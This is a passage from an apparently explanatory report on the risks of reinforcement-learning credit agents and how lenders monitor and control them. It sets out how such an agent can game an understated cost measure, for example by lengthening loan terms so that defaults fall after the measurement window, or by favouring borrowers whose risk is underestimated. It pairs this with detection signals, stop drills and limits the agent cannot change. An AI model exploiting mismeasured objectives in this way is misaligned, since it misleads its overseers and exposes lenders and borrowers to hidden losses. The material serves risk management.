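| Full retraining | $3.21 | $3.11 | 8.9 | 5.5 |

The restrictions reduced prediction error by 28% to 39% but reduced lost profit by only 3% to 10%. Most of the improvement came from the cash-flow restriction. Full retraining without restrictions produced a model that predicted risk less accurately than the old one but led to better decisions, so a lender should monitor the results of its decisions as well as its prediction error.

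The study offers only limited reassurance to a lender facing a recession, because the change it tested lowered risk. The old model's mistakes therefore mostly made the lender miss profitable increases. In a recession they would cause credit losses, and one of the seven restrictions, that a group's average risk cannot rise, would be false. Each outcome also covers twelve months, so a real lender would wait a year for its 1,000 observations. The simulated lender makes a single profit-maximising choice for each borrower, with no reinforcement learning and no loss limit.

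### The measured cost is not the risk

An agent looks for actions that earn a lot for each unit of measured cost. If the lender's measure understates an action's cost, that action will look better than it is, and the agent will take it more often, even without knowing about the error.

A cost measured over a fixed period can miss defaults that happen later. Suppose 4% of loans made under the old policy default in their first year and another 2% in the second. The agent learns to offer longer terms and smaller early payments, and its loans default at 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. A cost that counts only the first twelve months falls from 4% to 3%. Adding an estimate of later defaults, as recommended earlier for loans still open at year-end, corrects only part of the error if the estimate comes from the old policy's records. It adds 2%, for a total of 5%, while the true figure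 is 9%.

The lender can see the change in terms long before the second-year defaults occur. It should track the average loan term and the share of customers on payment holidays, and compare loans made in different months at the same age. If terms are lengthening, it can cap them until it has second-year results.

A cost that counts only balances also misses the risk from unused credit. In the first section's example, raising 10,000 credit limits by €400 each added €48,000 to the expected loss before anyone had spent more. Counting half of all unused credit corrects most of this error, but the agent may still favour customers who draw more than half of theirs. Unused credit growing faster than balances is the first sign to look for, and a cap on total credit limits stops that growth.

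The agent can also move lending towards people whose risk the lender underestimates. For example, a lender might estimate a 4% default probability for each of 10,000 accounts when the true figure is 7% for 500 of them. Those 500 customers carry larger balances, so they look more profitable at the same estimated risk, and the agent shifts credit towards them. If the lender loses 70% of the balance on each default and these customers' share of lending grows from 5% to 40%, the true expected loss rises from 2.9% to 3.6%, while the loss calculated from the 4% estimate stays at 2.8%.

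At first, a check on the whole portfolio would miss the error. The lender expects 400 defaults a year and gets about 415, which is well within normal variation. Among the 500 accounts, it expects 20 and gets about 35, which is unlikely to be chance. So the lender should compare predicted and actual defaults separately for each group to which the agent is giving more credit. Until it corrects the estimate, it can limit each group's share of new lending.

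### Customers and competitors respond

Niu and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in his 1976 critique that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. A lender that deploys an agent changes its own policy, so the warning applies even when the economy is stable.

If the agent raises credit limits after three months of full repayment, someone who plans to borrow heavily has a reason to repay in full for three months first. Full repayment then becomes a weaker sign of low risk. The lender may notice that many customers just meet the condition, or that balances jump soon after an increase. It can grant half of each increase first and see how the customer uses it before granting the rest.

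Fraudsters can respond faster. If payments under €50 pass without review, a thief can split €1,000 into 21 payments. A cluster of payments just below €50 is the warning sign, and capping the total value of payments from one card or device limits the loss.

Even honest customers change their behaviour. In Niu and colleagues' simulator, a customer who spends all of a 25% limit increase has 65% higher odds of an account write-off, which would raise a 4% probability to 6.4%. If the customer leaves the increase unused, the probability falls from 4% to 3.4%. These effects are assumptions built into the simulator, not estimates from real accounts. The card-limit studies described earlier left out such effects, because they kept each customer's default probability the same whatever the agent decided.

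Competitors can worsen a portfolio by taking its best customers. Suppose half of 10,000 equal-sized loans have a 2% default probability and half have 6%. If a rival takes half of the safer borrowers, the average default probability rises from 4% to 4.7% and the expected loss rises to 3.3%, above the limit. The expected number of defaults falls from 400 to 350, so a lender that watched only the count would think the portfolio was improving. The lender can detect the problem within weeks by tracking account closures and rejected offers among low-risk customers.

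To find out why defaults have risen, the lender can keep a random group of accounts under its old policy. If defaults rise in both groups, the cause is probably outside the agent. If they rise only among the agent's accounts, the cause is the agent's policy or the way people respond to it. Distinguishing a 6% default rate from a 4% one takes about 1,900 accounts in each group.

### Defaults arrive together

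A rule that checks each borrower separately gives no protection against a bad year, because the same recession affects all of them. The Vasicek single-factor model, which Tan notes underlies the capital formulas in banking regulation, describes how this happens. Each borrower's finances depend partly on the economy, z, and partly on personal luck. Given z, the default probability is

$$p(z)=\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{r}\,z}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)$$

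Here p is the long-run default probability, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together. A negative z represents a bad year. The table is for a large portfolio with p = 4% and a loss given default of 70%, so the average loss is 2.8% in every row.

| r | Loss rate in a one-in-20 year | Loss rate in a one-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
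| 0.04 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.15 | 7.9% | 12.5% |

The Basel capital rules set r at 0.04 for credit cards and 0.15 for mortgages. At 0.04, the default probability in a one-in-20 year is 7.3%. If the lender refused applicants with a default probability above 5%, these borrowers would all have passed when they applied, then all exceeded the limit in the same year.

An agent can make this worse without raising its average cost. If workers in one booming industry look slightly more profitable than other borrowers, it may lend mostly to them, and the portfolio will behave as if r were higher. The lender can detect this before any losses occur by tracking the share of lending that goes to each employer, industry and region. A later sign is that defaults cluster. With 10,000 accounts, independent defaults would average 33 a month with a standard deviation of about 6, so a standard deviation of 15 would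 mean that something links them. The lender can limit the concentration with caps on each industry and region, which it should set before lending begins.

Models can also fail together. If the approval system, the credit-limit agent and the shield all use the same default estimates, an error in those estimates gets past all three. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including the risk from shared data and assumptions. At least one cap, such as a maximum total exposure in euros, should therefore be independent of the default model.

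### The agent learns from its own decisions

The problem of missing outcomes, described in the section on testing, grows each time the lender retrains the agent on recent loans.

A lender might have 100 sound customer segments, each with a true default rate of 4%. Before each update, it collects 100 new loans per segment, and the agent drops any segment with eight or more defaults. At each update, a sound segment has a 4.8% chance of being dropped through bad luck. The lender then makes no new loans there, so it gets no data that could correct the mistake. After twelve updates, the agent will have stopped lending to about 44 of the 100 sound segments.

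The lender won't see a problem in its loss figures, because the remaining segments perform as expected. But it now depends on fewer kinds of customer, whose defaults may be more closely linked. If economic conditions worsen for these customers, the lender will have no recent data on anyone else.

The lender should count how many segments received a loan in the past year and investigate when the number falls. It can also make fewer mistakes by updating less often. If it waited for 400 loans per segment and dropped segments with 32 or more defaults, the cut-off would still be 8%, but the chance of dropping a sound segment would be well below one in 1,000. It can keep making a few loans to segments it has already dropped, using the small loss allowance proposed earlier. Twenty loans of €1,000 to a segment with a true default rate of 10% would have an expected loss of €1,400.

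### A monitoring routine

The lender first needs a margin below the limit. A recession affects the whole portfolio at once, so the margin has to cover the full rise in losses, not just the part that occurs before staff react. To stay within 3% when the default probability rises by half, the lender must normally keep its expected loss to no more than 2%. If loss given default also rises from 70% to 80%, the expected loss must normally be no more than 1.75%. The margin reduces income every year, and the lender has to decide how severe a recession it wants to withstand.

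Each early indicator then needs an alarm threshold. If 67 customers newly fall behind in a normal month, a threshold of 84 would catch a rise to 100 in its first month about 95% of the time and give a false alarm in about 2% of months. Raising the threshold to 92 would cut false alarms to 0.2% of months, but it would catch the rise that early only about 80% of the time. These figures assume that customers fall behind independently, so false alarms will be more common in practice. With ten independent indicators, each with a 2% false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in nearly a fifth of months.

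The lender can tolerate false alarms if the response does little harm. Freezing the agent's learning is one such response. It prevents updates based on figures that are a quarter out of date, but it does not reduce risk, because the frozen policy keeps lending. Switching to a fallback policy reduces risk but also reduces income, so it calls for a higher threshold.

| Event | Response | Who may reverse it |
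|---|---|---|
| An early indicator passes its lower threshold | Freeze learning and exploration, keep the current policy | The agent's owner, after explaining the cause |
| An indicator passes its upper threshold, or forecast losses exceed the internal limit | Use the fallback policy for new credit | The head of risk and an independent reviewer |
| A forbidden action reaches a customer, or the shield stops working | Stop all credit increases and other automated actions | The head of risk and an independent reviewer, after a repair and a new test |
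| Staff ask for a higher loss limit | Keep the existing limit in the meantime | The board |

The lender's old credit policy may be a poor fallback. In the recession example, it would also have approved people whose default probability had risen from 4% to 6%. A better fallback approves only the safest applicants, using simple rules that still work when the risk model is wrong.

Staff should practise stopping the agent on the live system. If the agent approves 2,000 credit increases of €400 at a steady rate over an eight-hour day, and staff need three hours to stop it, it will grant another €300,000 of credit in that time. The drill should also confirm that stopping the agent blocks increases already in the queue, which may otherwise go through.

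Any risk officer on duty should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should take two people whose bonuses don't depend on lending volume. The lender should log every override with a reason and an expiry date, because a temporary exception with no expiry date can easily become the new limit.

### Limits that training should never enforce alone

Training can only make a breach less likely. If the lender can check a limit before acting, it should do so in code that the agent cannot change. This applies to:

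- legal bans, such as the ban on raising limits for customers in persistent debt
- maximum credit per customer, per industry and in total
- liquidity limits and caps on a gateway's traffic
- limits on contacting or enforcing against debtors
- the command that stops the agent.

Training has to be the main way to enforce limits on expected losses, tail losses and fairness. Monitoring is there to catch violations that training doesn't prevent, and the cap on total exposure is there to limit losses if both fail.

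### What supervisors require

In the United States, the main guidance on such models dates from April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance recommends validating a model before use, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers, products and markets change. A model that no longer performs as expected may need to be adjusted or rebuilt. The guidance also recommends that models be challenged by experts who are independent and senior enough to force changes.

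The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance covers conventional statistical models and other AI, but excludes generative and "agentic" AI. The footnote that excludes them does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a reinforcement learning agent that carries out its own credit decisions. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules without a statistical basis, so a mask that enforces legal bans might be exempt, but the default-prediction model behind a shield would not be.

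On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers agentic systems, credit decisions and payments (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term, and bases the level of control on the possible consequences rather than on how advanced the technology is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists considerations that include monitoring rare harmful events as well as averages, testing arrangements for suspension and recovery, and having staff who can intervene in practice. The framework creates no new requirements. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes, which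 matters for an agent that keeps learning.

The European Union's AI Act will be binding and, as adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. An agent that only routes payments between gateways does not assess creditworthiness, so it falls outside this category. Providers of high-risk systems must allow human operators to override or stop them. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later decisions, which is close to the narrowing problem described above.

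These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), now in force, amended the Act. It moved the start date for high-risk uses such as credit assessment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union cited delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements as reasons for the changes. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss. A lender whose agent adjusts existing credit limits, rather than deciding on new applications, should check the final guidelines.
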